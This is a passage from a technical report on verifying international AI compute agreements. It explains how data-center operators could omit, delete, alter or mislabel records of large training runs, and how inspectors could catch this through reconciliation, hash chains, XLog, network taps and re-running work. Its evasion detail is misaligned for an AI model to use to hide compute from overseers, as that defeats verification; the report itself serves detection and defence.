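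The most serious weakness is that the operator controls nearly all these records unless inspectors install their own network taps. Falsifying the records consistently takes some care, because the sender's network card, each switch along the way and the receiver's card all count the same data, so changing one set of figures creates a mismatch with the others. When a tenant rents bare metal, the tenant holds the card counters and the provider holds the switch counters, so the two would have to cooperate. But if one company runs everything and sends all the readings to one database, a single administrator could remove the run from every stored reading at once.

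## How records could be falsified or deleted

Data centers lose and discard records for ordinary reasons, and inspectors need to know what that looks like before they can recognize a deliberate deletion. If there is no record of what 2,000 chips did for twelve days, for example, someone may have deleted it to hide a training run, or the data center may have lost or discarded it in the normal course of operations.

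### Ordinary loss

Slurm keeps job records indefinitely unless the site changes a setting. According to SchedMD's *slurmdbd.conf* manual page, a site can purge records a chosen number of months, days or hours after each job ends. With a 12-hour limit, the record of the twelve-day run would have disappeared by the middle of the day after it ended. Slurm can copy records to an archive file before purging them, but only if the site turns this on.

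*not enough job data stored in slurm database* (Huang, 2023) describes a loss of this kind at Washington University in St. Louis. In January 2023, a search for jobs from January to March 2022 found nothing. SchedMD's support staff said that the site purged job records after 12 months and had left archiving off, and that they could not recover the records without a separate backup. But the missing jobs were only ten to twelve months old, so a 12-month limit should have kept nearly all of them. Perhaps the site had used a shorter limit earlier. Nothing suggests that anyone at the university hid anything, but during an investigation, a gap that the site's settings did not fully explain would look suspicious.

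Other sites keep every job record. In *Plans to introduce purging parameters for the database job_script_table?*, Nielsen (2025) explains that the physics department at the Technical University of Denmark has records going back to its first job. Stored job scripts take up much more space, and Nielsen wanted to delete them after about a week. Slurm has allowed this since version 26.05 (Nielsen, *Purging of job_script and job_env from the database in 26.05*). Inspectors should therefore expect some honest sites to have complete job records but no scripts.

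Crashes can also destroy records. To save time, a site can have SlurmDBD write new entries to the database in batches, for example once a second, and a crash then loses the current batch. Such a crash could explain a missing start or end time, but it is unlikely to explain the loss of both for a job that ran for twelve days.

Large cloud providers delete some logs on a fixed schedule. The retention periods below come from the documentation for Amazon's AWS (*How CloudTrail works*), Microsoft's Azure (*Activity log in Azure Monitor*) and Google Cloud.

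| Log | Default retention | Can the customer delete entries? |
|---|---|---|
| AWS event history | 90 days | No |
| Azure activity log | 90 days | No |
| Google Cloud, administrative actions | 400 days, fixed | No |
| Google Cloud, most other logs | 30 days | The customer chooses what to store and for how long |

The first three logs record management actions, such as who started a virtual machine, but not what the machine then did. If a tenant started its machines on November 2, 2026, the AWS and Azure logs would show this until about January 31, 2027, and the Google Cloud log until about December 7, 2027. Customers can arrange to keep copies for longer, up to 12 years at Microsoft, but a tenant with something to hide could choose not to. The providers' internal billing and scheduler records may last longer than these logs.

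A missing record therefore proves little unless the agreement required the operator to keep it. Without such a rule, an operator may be telling the truth when it says it followed its normal policy, or it may have shortened the retention period just before the inspection. If the agreement required operators to keep job records for three years, losing them sooner would itself be a violation, and inspectors would not have to prove why it happened. The Danish department's experience suggests that such a requirement would be practical.

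### What a tenant, an administrator and a state could change

How someone could falsify or delete records depends on which systems they control. The table compares a tenant, an administrator who runs the cluster's software, and an operator backed by its government. The entries describe typical arrangements, which vary between sites.

| Record | Tenant | Cluster administrator | Operator with state backing |
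|---|---|---|---|
| Job name | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Job times and machines | Only in a scheduler it runs itself | Yes | Yes |
| Chip telemetry | Only on servers whose software it controls | Usually | Yes |
| Network switch counters | No | If the same team runs the network | Yes |
| Invoices | Only its own copy | Usually not | Yes, except customers' copies |
| Utility and bank records | No | No | Perhaps, if the companies take government orders |
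| Records held in other countries | No | No | Only with help from whoever holds them |

Cloud providers design their logs mainly to protect against tampering by customers. A customer cannot erase its entries from AWS's event history, and AWS also lets a parent company keep a log of its subsidiaries' accounts that the subsidiaries cannot change. These protections would not stop a provider from changing records on its own systems.

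An intruder may also gain the administrator's powers. Mogilevsky, Lee and Yurcik (2018), in *Defining a Comprehensive Threat Model for High Performance Computational Clusters*, point out that someone with administrative access could tamper with the scheduler and its logs, for example to change how much computing a user appears to have left. An attacker who controls even one server may be able to start work there without going through the scheduler. The paper uses figures from 2005, and some newer clusters are probably better protected. Still, an altered record does not prove that the operator altered it, and inspectors would need to find out who had access at the time. An agreement could require the operator to turn on an optional setting, described in SchedMD's manual, that logs the user, network address and type of every request to SlurmDBD.

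State backing helps an operator falsify records more by securing other people's cooperation than by adding technical skill. A government can order an electricity company to revise its readings and can forbid staff to talk to inspectors. It has much less power over a foreign customer's accounts or another country's satellite images.

### Omission, deletion, alteration and mislabeling

Records can be false in four main ways:

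- **Omission:** nobody ever creates a record of the work.
- **Deletion:** someone removes a record that existed.
- **Alteration:** someone changes a fact in the record, such as the end time or the number of chips.
- **Mislabeling:** the times and machines are correct, but the description is false.

| Act | Who could do it | Difficulty | What is most likely to expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | An administrator | Low, but it takes preparation | Busy chips with no job |
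| Deletion | An administrator; the operator for records outside the cluster | Low in one database, high across many systems | Leftover traces in other records |
| Alteration | The same | Moderate to high | Conflicts with neighboring jobs and measurements |
| Mislabeling | Anyone who can submit a job | Very low for the label, higher for the supporting evidence | Code, output, network traffic and interviews |

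Running work outside Slurm leaves fewer traces in the scheduler than deleting a job's records afterward, because Slurm never gives the work a job number. But whoever does this must plan it before the work starts, and then has to explain why the chips were unavailable to everyone else.

Altering a job record without leaving inconsistencies is difficult. Suppose an administrator changed the end of the twelve-day run from November 14 to November 4. The record would then show a harmless-looking two-day job, but 2,000 chips would have no recorded work for the following ten days. To fill that gap, the administrator would have to invent other jobs, each with its own user, telemetry and invoice. SchedMD's support staff advise against editing the accounting database by hand, even for honest reasons, because administrators could easily delete the wrong entries or make the records inconsistent.

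Mislabeling avoids nearly all of these problems because the recorded chips, hours, energy and price can stay the same. An operator that planned ahead would therefore probably choose mislabeling, while someone who did not expect an inspection is more likely to delete records.

### Traces of a deletion

The simplest way to look for deleted records is to check for gaps in the job numbers. Slurm numbers jobs in the order it receives them, so if the records go from 704210 to 704212, a job may be missing. If job 704210 arrived at 08:13 on November 2 and job 704212 at 08:16, the missing job arrived between those times. The database also gives each entry a separate index number, so a deletion can leave a second gap.

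Usage totals can reveal much more. Slurm regularly adds up how much computing each account used, and it keeps the totals under a different retention setting from the job records. If someone deleted job 704211 but left the totals alone, inspectors could subtract the surviving jobs from each day's total. For the twelve-day run, they would find:

| Date | GPU-hours in the total but not in any job record |
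|---|---|
| November 2 | 5,000 |
| November 3 to 13 | 48,000 each day |
| November 14 | 43,000 |

The differences add up to 576,000 GPU-hours. On each full day the difference is 48,000 GPU-hours, so the missing job used 2,000 chips (48,000 ÷ 24). If it used the same number of chips throughout, the differences on the first and last days show that it ran from 21:30 on November 2 to 21:30 on November 14. Inspectors would therefore know almost everything in the deleted record except the user, machines and job name. This works only if the site has configured Slurm to track GPUs. An administrator who knew about the totals could also change them, so matching totals do not prove that nobody deleted anything.

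Backups may still contain a deleted record. Inspectors could compare the current database with a copy from November 15 to see which entries are missing. An ordinary purge would remove all the old entries, while a deliberate deletion might remove just one. A job's steps may also survive in Slurm's database after someone deletes the main entry. Other traces lie outside the scheduler, in invoices, login records, storage logs and saved monitoring data.

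All these signs can have innocent causes.

| Sign | Innocent causes |
|---|---|
| Gap in job numbers | A search that left out held jobs; an outage that lost records |
| Job numbers that start again from a low value | Slurm reached its maximum number and reset |
| Totals larger than the surviving jobs | A routine purge; time that an administrator had reserved |
| Job in a backup but not in the database | A routine purge after the backup |
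| Invoice with no matching job | The customer paid for chips it did not use, or ran its own scheduler |
| Server activity with no matching job | Maintenance tests; an intruder |

Inspectors can often tell why a record is missing by checking what else is missing. An outage should affect every job that started or ended during it, and a purge should affect every job older than a certain date. A single missing job of 576,000 GPU-hours, surrounded by complete records of two-minute jobs, would be much harder to explain as an outage or a purge. Inspectors could also compare the number of gaps in November with the number in months that nobody suspects.

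### Removing one job from five records

Suppose a tenant rented the 2,000 chips and submitted the twelve-day run through the operator's scheduler, and the operator later decided to hide it. Based on the figures in earlier sections, the run would have left evidence in at least five places.

| Record | What the run left there | Who else would have to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler database | One job entry, its steps, and 576,000 GPU-hours in the usage totals | Nobody outside the operator |
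| Chip telemetry | About 2 billion power readings, at one per chip per second | Nobody outside the operator |
| Network records | About 1.2 million TB of traffic, in the 70-billion-parameter example | Nobody outside the operator |
| Billing | A charge of about $1.15 million | The tenant and its bank |
| Utility meter | About 500 megawatt-hours of extra energy over twelve days | The electricity company |

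The operator would have to replace the 2 billion power readings with readings from idle chips, because erasing them would leave 2,000 chips with no telemetry, which would attract attention. The utility meter would then show more power than the chips' records. To hide the discrepancy, the electricity company would have to lower 1,152 quarter-hour readings and perhaps send a corrected bill.

The operator could instead leave the meter alone and invent a customer whose jobs explain the power use. It would still need new job records, believable telemetry and a source for the $1.15 million. Either approach would take far more work than giving the run a false name at the start.

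The number of outside parties holding records matters more than the number of records. If the operator ran the job for itself, there would be no tenant and no bank payment, and only the electricity company would hold evidence that the operator could not edit. If the government controlled both the operator and the electricity company, it could coordinate changes to all the remaining records.

### North Korea's 1992 declaration

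North Korea's first nuclear declaration shows how inspectors can catch a state that controls its own records. North Korea submitted it on May 4, 1992, the month after its inspection agreement with the IAEA took effect. According to Fischer (1997), in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, the government showed inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium and said this was all it had ever separated from reactor fuel, in a single operation in 1990.

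Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and of the waste from the same plant, and by July the results conflicted with the declaration. IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) explains that the plutonium matched neither the declared history of the fuel nor the waste. According to Fischer, the analyses showed that plutonium had been separated in several operations. American satellite images also showed two undeclared buildings of a kind that usually holds nuclear waste. The government had tried to disguise them with trees and other camouflage.

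The IAEA noted that mistakes in such reports are common and that closer investigation normally resolves them. In North Korea's case, it resolved some minor discrepancies but not the major ones. When the agency asked for historical records and access to the two sites, North Korea refused, objecting that the sites were military. In March 1993 it announced that it would withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

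The IAEA still did not know whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. Fuel rods in the reactor could have helped answer this, but in May 1994 North Korea removed the fuel without letting inspectors select and secure the rods they needed. The IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement Between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1994) describes the resulting situation as irreversible. Inspectors also found broken seals at the separation plant, and the government later refused to let them audit the operating records.

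Inspectors disproved North Korea's account by testing physical material, which they cannot do for past computing. The case also shows that evidence of a false declaration may not reveal the size of the violation. Similarly, an unexplained rise in a data center's power use might prove that the operator hid some work without showing whether that work exceeded 10^24 FLOP.

### False measurements at British Nuclear Fuels

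The second case occurred at Sellafield, in northwest England, where British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL) made pellets of mixed uranium and plutonium fuel. POST's *Mixed Oxide Nuclear Fuel (MOX)*, a briefing from the British Parliament's science office, explains that a laser automatically measured the diameter of every pellet. Workers then checked about 5 percent of the accepted pellets by hand and typed the results into a spreadsheet. Some workers skipped this check and copied earlier results. *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure, Analysing the EuSpRIG Horror Story Corpus* (2026) describes how they copied old spreadsheets and changed the lot numbers.

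On August 20, 1999, a member of the quality-control team noticed that the data for successive lots were too similar. A minister confirmed in Parliament that this person was a contractor from an employment agency (Hansard, 2001). A worker admitted the falsification on September 3. BNFL informed the nuclear regulator on September 10, the same day a newspaper told the company that it planned to publish the story. The company first estimated that workers had falsified data for 11 lots, but an internal investigation found 22, according to The Independent.

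The regulator found that four of the five shifts were involved to some extent. It could not establish a motive, but NEI Magazine quotes its view that tedious work and an easily manipulated data system contributed. Because the automatic measurements covered every pellet, the regulator concluded that the fuel was safe. Thorne (2012) is more critical, arguing in *The misuse of spreadsheets in the nuclear fuel industry* that some pellets sent to Japan were of unknown mass and quality.

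Repeated data exposed the workers at BNFL, and inspectors of data centers could look for it too. An operator that invents a job may copy the telemetry from a real one, and two real jobs would almost never produce the same million power readings in the same order. Searching for such repetitions would take little computing power. Less exact similarities are harder to judge. BNFL later found more lots with "unusual" data, but a company representative told edie, an environmental news site, that these had not been falsified.

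In an earlier incident at the plant, in 1996, someone accidentally deleted measurements for German fuel that had already passed the check, and staff filled the gap with data from a previous lot, according to Hansard (2000). When this came out, the German reactor's owner shut it down and replaced the fuel, although nobody had suggested that the fuel was unsafe. An agreement that severely punished every missing record could encourage data-center staff to fill gaps with false data too. An agreement should instead treat operators that promptly report a loss more leniently than those that conceal it.

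### How much protection does consistency give?

Records are harder to falsify when they have to agree with each other. A person who deletes a job has to know every system that recorded it and finish before inspectors copy the data. Suppose that changing each of the five records above has a 20 percent chance of introducing a mistake that inspectors would notice. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67 percent. Each additional person who has to help is also a possible whistleblower.

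However, the mistakes may not be independent. An operator that controls all five systems could have one team falsify all the records and test them against one another before handing them over. The operator could also run the same consistency checks as the inspectors. In that case, adding a sixth internal system might hardly change the chance of detection.

Falsifying records from the start is even easier, because ordinary software will copy the false information from one system to the next. If the billing program gets its customer names from the scheduler, a false account name will appear in both. The monitoring system may also take its job labels from the scheduler. Inspectors might then find three records that agree but all depend on a single entry. They should ask where each system gets its information and count records from the same source as one.

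Consistent records are therefore strong evidence against a hurried deletion or an administrator acting alone, but weak evidence against a planned deception by an operator that controls every source. Neither cryptographic commitments nor reconciliation would expose a label that was false when it was first recorded. To detect planned deception, inspectors need at least one measurement from a source the operator does not control, and some evidence of what the program did.

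### Do other tenants make falsification harder?

Independent customers can provide some of that outside evidence. If the operator claims that a customer used 2,000 chips in November, inspectors can ask the customer for its contract, its payments and any job records it kept. A real customer could deny having rented the chips. Customers might also have complained if the operator had taken away machines they were paying for.

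These confirmations can put an upper limit on the computing left for a hidden run. The 10,000-chip facility has 7.2 million GPU-hours available in 30 days. If trustworthy customers confirmed 93 percent of those hours, about 504,000 would remain, slightly too few for a run of 10^24 FLOP at half of the 16-bit peak speed. To rule out such a run at full 8-bit speed, customers would have to confirm just over 98 percent. Even then, they would confirm only that they had held the chips, and one of them might have carried out the run.

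But falsification is also easier to hide at a shared facility. One invented company would stand out at a site with a single declared user, but it could easily go unnoticed among 200 tenants that come and go. Privacy rules give the operator a legitimate reason to withhold details. The tenants' changing workloads also make power readings harder to interpret. A customer that has closed its account may no longer have records or staff who remember the work.

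There seems to be no direct evidence that settles which effect is larger, but it probably depends on who the customers are. A private operator with many established foreign customers would struggle to falsify a large share of its records, because too many outsiders could contradict it. A government facility whose customers are all domestic companies offers much less protection against falsification, since the state could set up some of those companies itself and pressure the rest. Inspectors should therefore give weight to a customer's confirmation only if they have reason to believe the customer could safely contradict the operator.

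## Making later changes to records detectable

If nobody outside has a copy of the records, an operator that controls all its own systems can rewrite the records together so that they still agree. Inspectors can make such changes detectable without taking a copy, by collecting a short fingerprint of each record before the operator has any reason to change it. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a fingerprint of fixed length, which is 32 bytes for the widely used SHA-256. Changing a single character of the file changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint.

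### A chain of three job records

In a hash chain, each fingerprint is computed from a record and the previous fingerprint. A toy function might add the job's GPU-hours to seven times the previous fingerprint, divide by 997 and keep the remainder. For the first record, the previous fingerprint is set to zero.

| Job | GPU-hours | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
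| 704210 | 1,500 | 503 | 503 |
| 704211 | 576,000, later changed to 96,000 | 264 | 818 |
| 704212 | 40 | 891 | 781 |

For the second job, 576,000 + 7 × 503 is 579,521, which leaves a remainder of 264. Suppose an administrator later edits this record to make the twelve-day run look like a two-day job. Its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither does the third, although nobody touched the third job. In a chain with a million later entries, all million would fail. (The toy function would accept 576,997 GPU-hours in place of 576,000. With SHA-256, nobody can find such a substitute.)

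The administrator can repair the chain by recalculating every fingerprint after the change. The new series of 503, 818 and 781 is as consistent as the old one, so inspectors who see only the operator's files will find nothing wrong. They can detect the change only if the operator has already made a commitment by giving the original last fingerprint, 891, to someone outside its control.

Commitments take almost no storage or computation. One SHA-256 fingerprint an hour adds up to about 280 kilobytes a year, and an ordinary processor could fingerprint a day's telemetry from the 10,000-chip facility in minutes. Frequent commitments matter because an operator can still rewrite any records it has not yet committed to. An operator making hourly commitments would have handed over 288 fingerprints by the end of the twelve-day run, each covering records that showed the run in progress.

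The operator must add a long random number to each record before computing the fingerprint, because inspectors could otherwise guess the contents of a short record by trying every possibility. Several recipients must also compare the fingerprints they receive, in case the operator keeps two versions of the records and sends fingerprints of different versions to different recipients.

### Proving one record without showing the rest

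To check one old entry in a chain against the latest fingerprint, an inspector has to work through every later entry. A Merkle tree makes this much faster. The operator computes a fingerprint of each record, joins the fingerprints in pairs, computes a fingerprint of each pair, and repeats this until only one is left. This last fingerprint, the root, commits the operator to every record.

When inspectors select a record, the operator shows them that record and one neighboring fingerprint from each level of the tree. The inspectors use these to recompute the root and compare it with the one they already hold. For the roughly 20,000 jobs that the Kalos cluster ran in six months, this check would need 15 fingerprints, or 480 bytes, and the inspectors would learn nothing about the other jobs.

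The proof shows that a record belongs to the set, but the set could still be incomplete. An agreement could reduce this problem by giving each chip a separate place in the tree for every hour. The 10,000-chip facility would fill 7.2 million places in 30 days, and a proof for any one of them would need 23 fingerprints. Inspectors could then pick a chip and an hour at random, and the operator would have to show the entry it had committed to at the time, even if that was only "idle".

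### Replacing the key after every entry

Hourly commitments leave the current hour's records unprotected, so an intruder who takes over a server could erase the traces of the break-in before the next fingerprint is sent. Some logging programs shorten this unprotected period by computing a tag for each entry as soon as it appears. A tag is a fingerprint that also depends on a secret key, so someone without the key cannot produce a valid one.

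An intruder might steal the key, however. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, present a method called XLog that replaces the key after every entry. The server and an outside auditor start with the same secret. For each new entry, XLog does three things:

1. It computes a tag for the entry with the current key and combines it with the running tag for all earlier entries.
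2. It derives a new key and a new secret state from the old state, using a function that nobody can run backward.
3. It overwrites the old key and state.

In symbols, the running tag after entry i is

T(i) = T(i − 1) ⊕ G(K(i), M(i))

where M(i) is the entry, K(i) is its key, G is the function that computes the tag, and ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit. An intruder who steals today's key can sign new entries but cannot recover yesterday's key. The auditor kept the starting secret, so it can regenerate every key and recompute the running tag.

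XLog also saves the running tag periodically. If the log fails the check, the auditor looks for the last saved tag that still matches and can trust the entries up to that point. XLog encrypts the saved tags because an intruder could otherwise delete recent entries and present an old tag as the current one. Zhao and colleagues show that this attack works against an earlier system that stored its tags unencrypted. They also prove that anyone trying to alter entries from before a break-in without being detected would have to break the underlying function or guess a tag. The tags in their software have 64 bits, so a guess would succeed about once in 18 quintillion tries.

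Nitro, a complete logging system built on XLog, was tested on virtual machines with 36 processor cores. In seven stress tests, Nitro lost between 0 and 2.2 percent of log entries, while QuickLog2, the best earlier system of this type, lost 31 to 98 percent. Adding XLog to an existing logger without redesigning the logger gave losses of 10 to 52 percent. Nitro's overhead was 10 to 25 times lower than that of earlier systems under stress and 2 to 10 times lower with ordinary programs. The preferred settings added less than 32 percent to processor time under stress. In 20 simulations of each of two attacks, Nitro detected the tampering and identified the intact entries every time.

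The losses matter to inspectors because a log that drops most of its entries under load lets an operator explain away any gap as an innocent loss. But Nitro records the requests that programs make to the operating system, such as opening a file, and nobody seems to have tried it on an AI cluster. Nitro is also designed for a machine that is trustworthy until an intruder takes it over. A dishonest operator controls the machine from the first day, so it could copy the starting secret and re-sign any records it changed. XLog would therefore help most against intruders and against administrators who later try to cover something up. It would also make it harder for an operator to blame an intruder for an altered record.

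### Log validation at cloud providers

AWS already offers a hash chain to customers who keep their own copies of its account logs. According to AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity*, its CloudTrail service computes a SHA-256 fingerprint of each log file and creates an hourly "digest" file that lists the fingerprints. AWS signs the digest with a private key. According to *CloudTrail digest file structure*, each digest also includes the fingerprint and signature of the previous one, so a deleted digest leaves a break in the chain. CloudTrail creates a digest even for an hour with no activity, so a customer can show that there was nothing to log. An AWS tool works backward through the digests and lists any period it cannot validate.

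AWS's *Enabling log file integrity validation for CloudTrail* says the feature is on by default for new logging set up through the website. The customer can turn it off, which breaks the chain. If a tenant had turned it off on November 2 and back on after November 14, no digests would cover the twelve-day run. Inspectors would see that something was missing but not what the tenant had done. Outages and storage errors can also delay digests, so a chain can look broken for a while even if no one has tampered with it.

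AWS holds the signing key, so the digests are good evidence that a tenant hasn't changed the records but much weaker evidence that AWS hasn't, because AWS could sign a new set. Write-once storage, which AWS, Microsoft and Google all sell, has the same limitation. It prevents files from being deleted or overwritten before a set date, but the provider enforces that restriction. If the provider is the party under inspection, it has to give the fingerprints of its records to someone else.

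### A false entry stays false

All these methods show only that a record has not changed since the operator committed to it, so they do not catch a label that was false from the start. Commitments still make lying somewhat harder, because the operator has to choose its story when the job starts, before it knows which records inspectors will draw or what other evidence they will have. But an operator that planned the violation would have a story ready. To check whether the original entry was true, inspectors could use readings that the chips sign, taps on the network, or a second run of some of the work.

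### Readings signed by the chip

A chip could sign its own power and memory readings with a key that never leaves the hardware. If an operator edited the readings afterward, the signature would no longer be valid. Rahman and Tajdari's detector needs three protections that today's chips lack. Signing is one of them, and it would be of little use without the other two.

The monitoring program must get its readings from a part of the chip that the operator's software cannot alter. Otherwise the chip would sign false numbers. The signed message must also include a fresh random number from the inspectors, or the operator could record the readings of a harmless job and replay them during a training run. The chip must also check the monitoring program when it starts, so that the operator cannot substitute one that classifies everything as inference.

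Even with all three protections, one state would have to trust a chip that another state's companies had designed. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a 2026 working draft by Naci Cankaya of MIRI, advises against relying on that trust. It notes that researchers have created hidden flaws by changing only the chemical treatment of the silicon, without adding or moving any circuits. Arms-control researchers have spent about thirty years trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Signed telemetry may be more useful for a government inspecting its own companies, since both would probably trust the chipmaker.

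### Network taps that inspectors control

A network tap collects evidence from the cable, so it does not depend on what the chip or its software reports. A splitter, which can be as simple as two strands of glass fused together, sends a copy of the light signal to the tap while the original continues to its destination. In the overview's proposed design, the tap computes a fingerprint of each group of data packets and sends only the fingerprints to the inspectors, while the operator keeps the data.

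Neither side has to trust the other's equipment. The operator might suspect that the tap is also sending out the operator's secrets, so a second splitter gives the operator a copy of the tap's output. The operator checks this copy by recomputing the fingerprints. A tap built to leak data could still hide a message in the timing or color of the light, so the operator converts the signal to electricity and back before it leaves. Another splitter lets the inspectors confirm that this conversion didn't change the fingerprints. The tap has fixed circuits and no software to hack.

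The taps would sit on the links that carry prompts, answers and files. The network between chips is much faster and carries intermediate numbers that mean little on their own, so tapping it would be harder and more expensive. For inference, the design avoids tapping that network by putting a few hundred chips into a closed unit whose only outside connection is a tapped link. The twelve-day run would not fit into one such unit, so its 250 servers would have to send their updates, about 17 TB per server per hour in the earlier example, across tapped links. To monitor a large training run that an agreement permits, inspectors would need a bigger unit or taps on the chip network, probably on a random selection of its links.

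An operator could try to get data past the taps by radio or through the power lines. The goal in the overview is to keep such hidden channels below a few kilobits a second, because blocking them completely would be far harder. That limit should stop anyone from smuggling out a large model, since a 140 GB file would take about 35 years to send at one kilobit a second.

Similar equipment already works in other industries. The Frankfurt stock exchange uses 60 devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic, and about 100 American telecom companies use taps to carry out legal wiretaps. But these taps do not have to withstand a hostile state that owns the building. Nobody has yet built all the components with fixed circuits, and engineers are still testing whether splitters work reliably at the speeds of the fastest AI networks.

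### Running selected work again

Fingerprints from a tap show that certain data crossed a cable at a certain time. Inspectors can check whether the declared model produced that data by running the model again on the same input and comparing the results.

Two runs of the same computation may not match exactly, even if the operator is honest. Chips round the result of every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. According to the overview, an operator can make its work reproducible by avoiding programs that add numbers in an unpredictable order and by recording the type of chip, the exact model parameters, how the work is split among chips, the software versions, and the number of requests in each batch. Only the number of requests per batch changes while an inference service is running. Cankaya has used this method to reproduce exactly the output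 of Qwen3 4B, a small open model, though the software is not yet optimized for speed.

Inspectors also need fast chips for the second run, and they may not trust any that are available. They can use an untrusted chip if they give it the input but withhold the operator's claimed result, because the chip cannot copy a result it has not received. A much simpler trusted device then compares the two results.

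Training is harder to check because each step depends on the one before. To repeat part of a run, inspectors would need a saved copy of the partly trained model, the exact data for the next steps, and a later saved copy to compare with the result. Repeating a random 1 percent of the twelve-day run, rather than all of it, would take 5,760 GPU-hours and cost about $11,500 at $2 per GPU-hour. That would test whether the declared steps led from one saved model to the next, but exact repetition on thousands of chips is well beyond what Cankaya has demonstrated.

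Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the second run. Such a proof lets an operator show that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the private data behind it. The overview cites the zkLLM system, which needed 803 seconds on one A100 to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 tokens. The chip could do the processing itself in under a second. The extra computation is still manageable because inspectors need proofs for only a sample of requests. In a fleet of 200,000 chips, 100 chips making proofs could cover about 11,000 requests a day. If every proof passed, inspectors could be 95 percent confident that less than 0.028 percent of the declared requests were false. A model 100 times larger would need about 1,000 chips for the same result.

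*Towards Verifiable Network Telemetry without Special Purpose Hardware* (An, Zhu et al., 2025) applies zero-knowledge proofs to network flow records. With a similar method, an operator could answer a question such as "Did more than 50 servers exchange heavy traffic?" without revealing its customers' addresses. The proof would show only that the answer followed from the records, so inspectors would still need evidence that the records were true.

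### From a captured request to a verdict

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* combines capture, commitment, sampling and re-running in one procedure. Suppose a customer sends a question to the "chat-inference" service after inspectors have installed the system.

1. The question and the answer cross a tapped link. The tap computes fingerprints of all the traffic without picking out this request.
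2. The fingerprints go to both sides. The operator stores the traffic itself, along with a list of what each part of it is supposed to contain.
3. Weeks later, the inspectors choose some of the fingerprints at random. They send their choice over a one-way link to a secure room inside the data center.
4. The operator supplies the matching traffic and the settings needed to repeat the work. Computers in the room check the traffic against the fingerprints.
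5. The computers run the declared model on the question and compare the result with the captured answer.
6. Screening software checks whether the work complied with the agreement, for example whether it was inference and used an approved model.
7. The room releases a result only if all its computers agree. If there is no problem, the result can consist of nothing more than the fingerprints the inspectors chose.

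The room would have at least three independent sets of computers, one trusted by the operator's side, one by the inspectors' side and one by a third party.

| What happens | What it means |
|---|---|
| The operator's data is missing or does not match the fingerprint | The operator has failed the check |
| The second run gives a different answer | The settings were false, the equipment failed, or the chips did other work |
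| The computers in the room disagree | The room releases no verdict, and both sides investigate |

A successful check shows that the declared model produced the declared answer, but the chips could also have done other work that day. The design therefore adds a form of reconciliation that compares the amount of verified work with what the hardware could have done in the same time.

Inspectors could also test whether a machine has room for a hidden program. They would fill its memory with random data and then ask it to return randomly chosen pieces, with a deadline too short for it to fetch them from elsewhere. Filling the working memory of a few hundred chips would take tens of minutes, and filling their drives would take hours. The company Amodo Design has run early experiments with this method.

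### Readiness and cost in late 2026

| Tool | What exists | Known cost | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chains and Merkle trees | Everyday technology | Almost nothing | A duty to hand over the fingerprints |
| Keys that change with each entry | Nitro, tested on virtual machines | Under 32% more processor time under stress | Trials on AI clusters |
| Cloud log validation | A standard AWS feature | One small file an hour | Protection against the provider |
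| Signed chip telemetry | Designs only | Unknown | All three protections |
| Network taps | Ordinary taps and separate components | Target: below 10% of the hardware's cost | A complete, attack-tested system |
| Re-running inference | Exact replay of one small model | Depends on the sample | Faster replay, a secure room |
| Re-running training | Much less developed | Depends on the sample | Exact replay at large scale |
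| Zero-knowledge proofs | Proofs for a 13-billion-parameter model | 803 seconds on one A100 | Larger models, exact rounding |

The figure for network taps, ideally below 1 percent, is what Cankaya thinks governments and companies would accept for the whole system, not an estimate of its actual cost. Assuming $30,000 per chip, 1 percent would be $3 million for the 10,000-chip facility. Cankaya also wants engineers to be able to install the system within weeks or months. That looks optimistic given that Harack and colleagues expect five years of serious effort, especially since nobody has yet built a full prototype.

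Research is moving quickly. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that over 100 researchers and engineers met in May 2026 to discuss how outsiders can get trustworthy evidence about AI systems, including by repeating computations and using zero-knowledge proofs. In an update to the draft, Cankaya says the published version is already outdated. Zero-knowledge proofs now look closer to practical use than that version assumed, and they could remove the need for the secure room. Some less intrusive ways of capturing evidence than network taps also seem promising.

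### Objections to the design

Exact replay may be too burdensome for a working data center, because a single unpredictable program is enough to break it and any software update could introduce one. Developers have their own reasons to want repeatable results, which make faults easier to find and can make training more stable. This answers the concern well for inference but is less convincing for training, where data loading, calculations and communication among thousands of chips must all behave identically in the original run and the replay.

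False alarms could also undermine the system. Cankaya assumes that a state will not cheat if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the gain, but this works only if a failed check leads to consequences. Suppose one honest check in 10,000 fails for technical reasons. With 11,000 checks a day, inspectors would see about one false alarm daily and might learn to ignore them. A cheater could then hide a small amount of work among the false alarms. At the 100,000-chip site, 0.01 percent of the computing over 90 days is 21,600 GPU-hours, far too little for a run of 10^24 FLOP. If the false-alarm rate were 1 percent, however, the cheater could hide 2.2 million GPU-hours, enough for nearly four such runs. Comparing fingerprints should easily achieve the lower rate, but software that judges the purpose of a piece of work may not.

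The inspected state might worry more about its secrets, because the computers in the secure room would handle model files and customers' data. According to the overview, a leak of even a few bits could matter there. A malicious device could leak one bit at a time by failing on purpose, so both sides would have to agree on how many faults to tolerate. The room might need only three racks of equipment, which would make it much easier to guard than a whole data center. It is unknown whether security agencies would accept this arrangement.

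None of these tools covers a data center that inspectors do not know about, and slow or expensive monitoring would give developers a reason to move work to one.

### Computing done before installation

A commitment makes changes to a record detectable only if they are made after the operator hands over the fingerprint. If an operator computes fingerprints of last year's job records today, they will match the records as they are now, including any changes the operator made last week. XLog's keys likewise protect only entries logged after it is installed. Chips did not sign their earlier readings, and taps cannot capture traffic that has already passed.

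Inspectors could still repeat an old training job if the operator had kept the code, the data and the saved models. A match would be evidence that the declared work produces the declared model. It would not show when or where the original run took place, or what the other chips were doing at the time.

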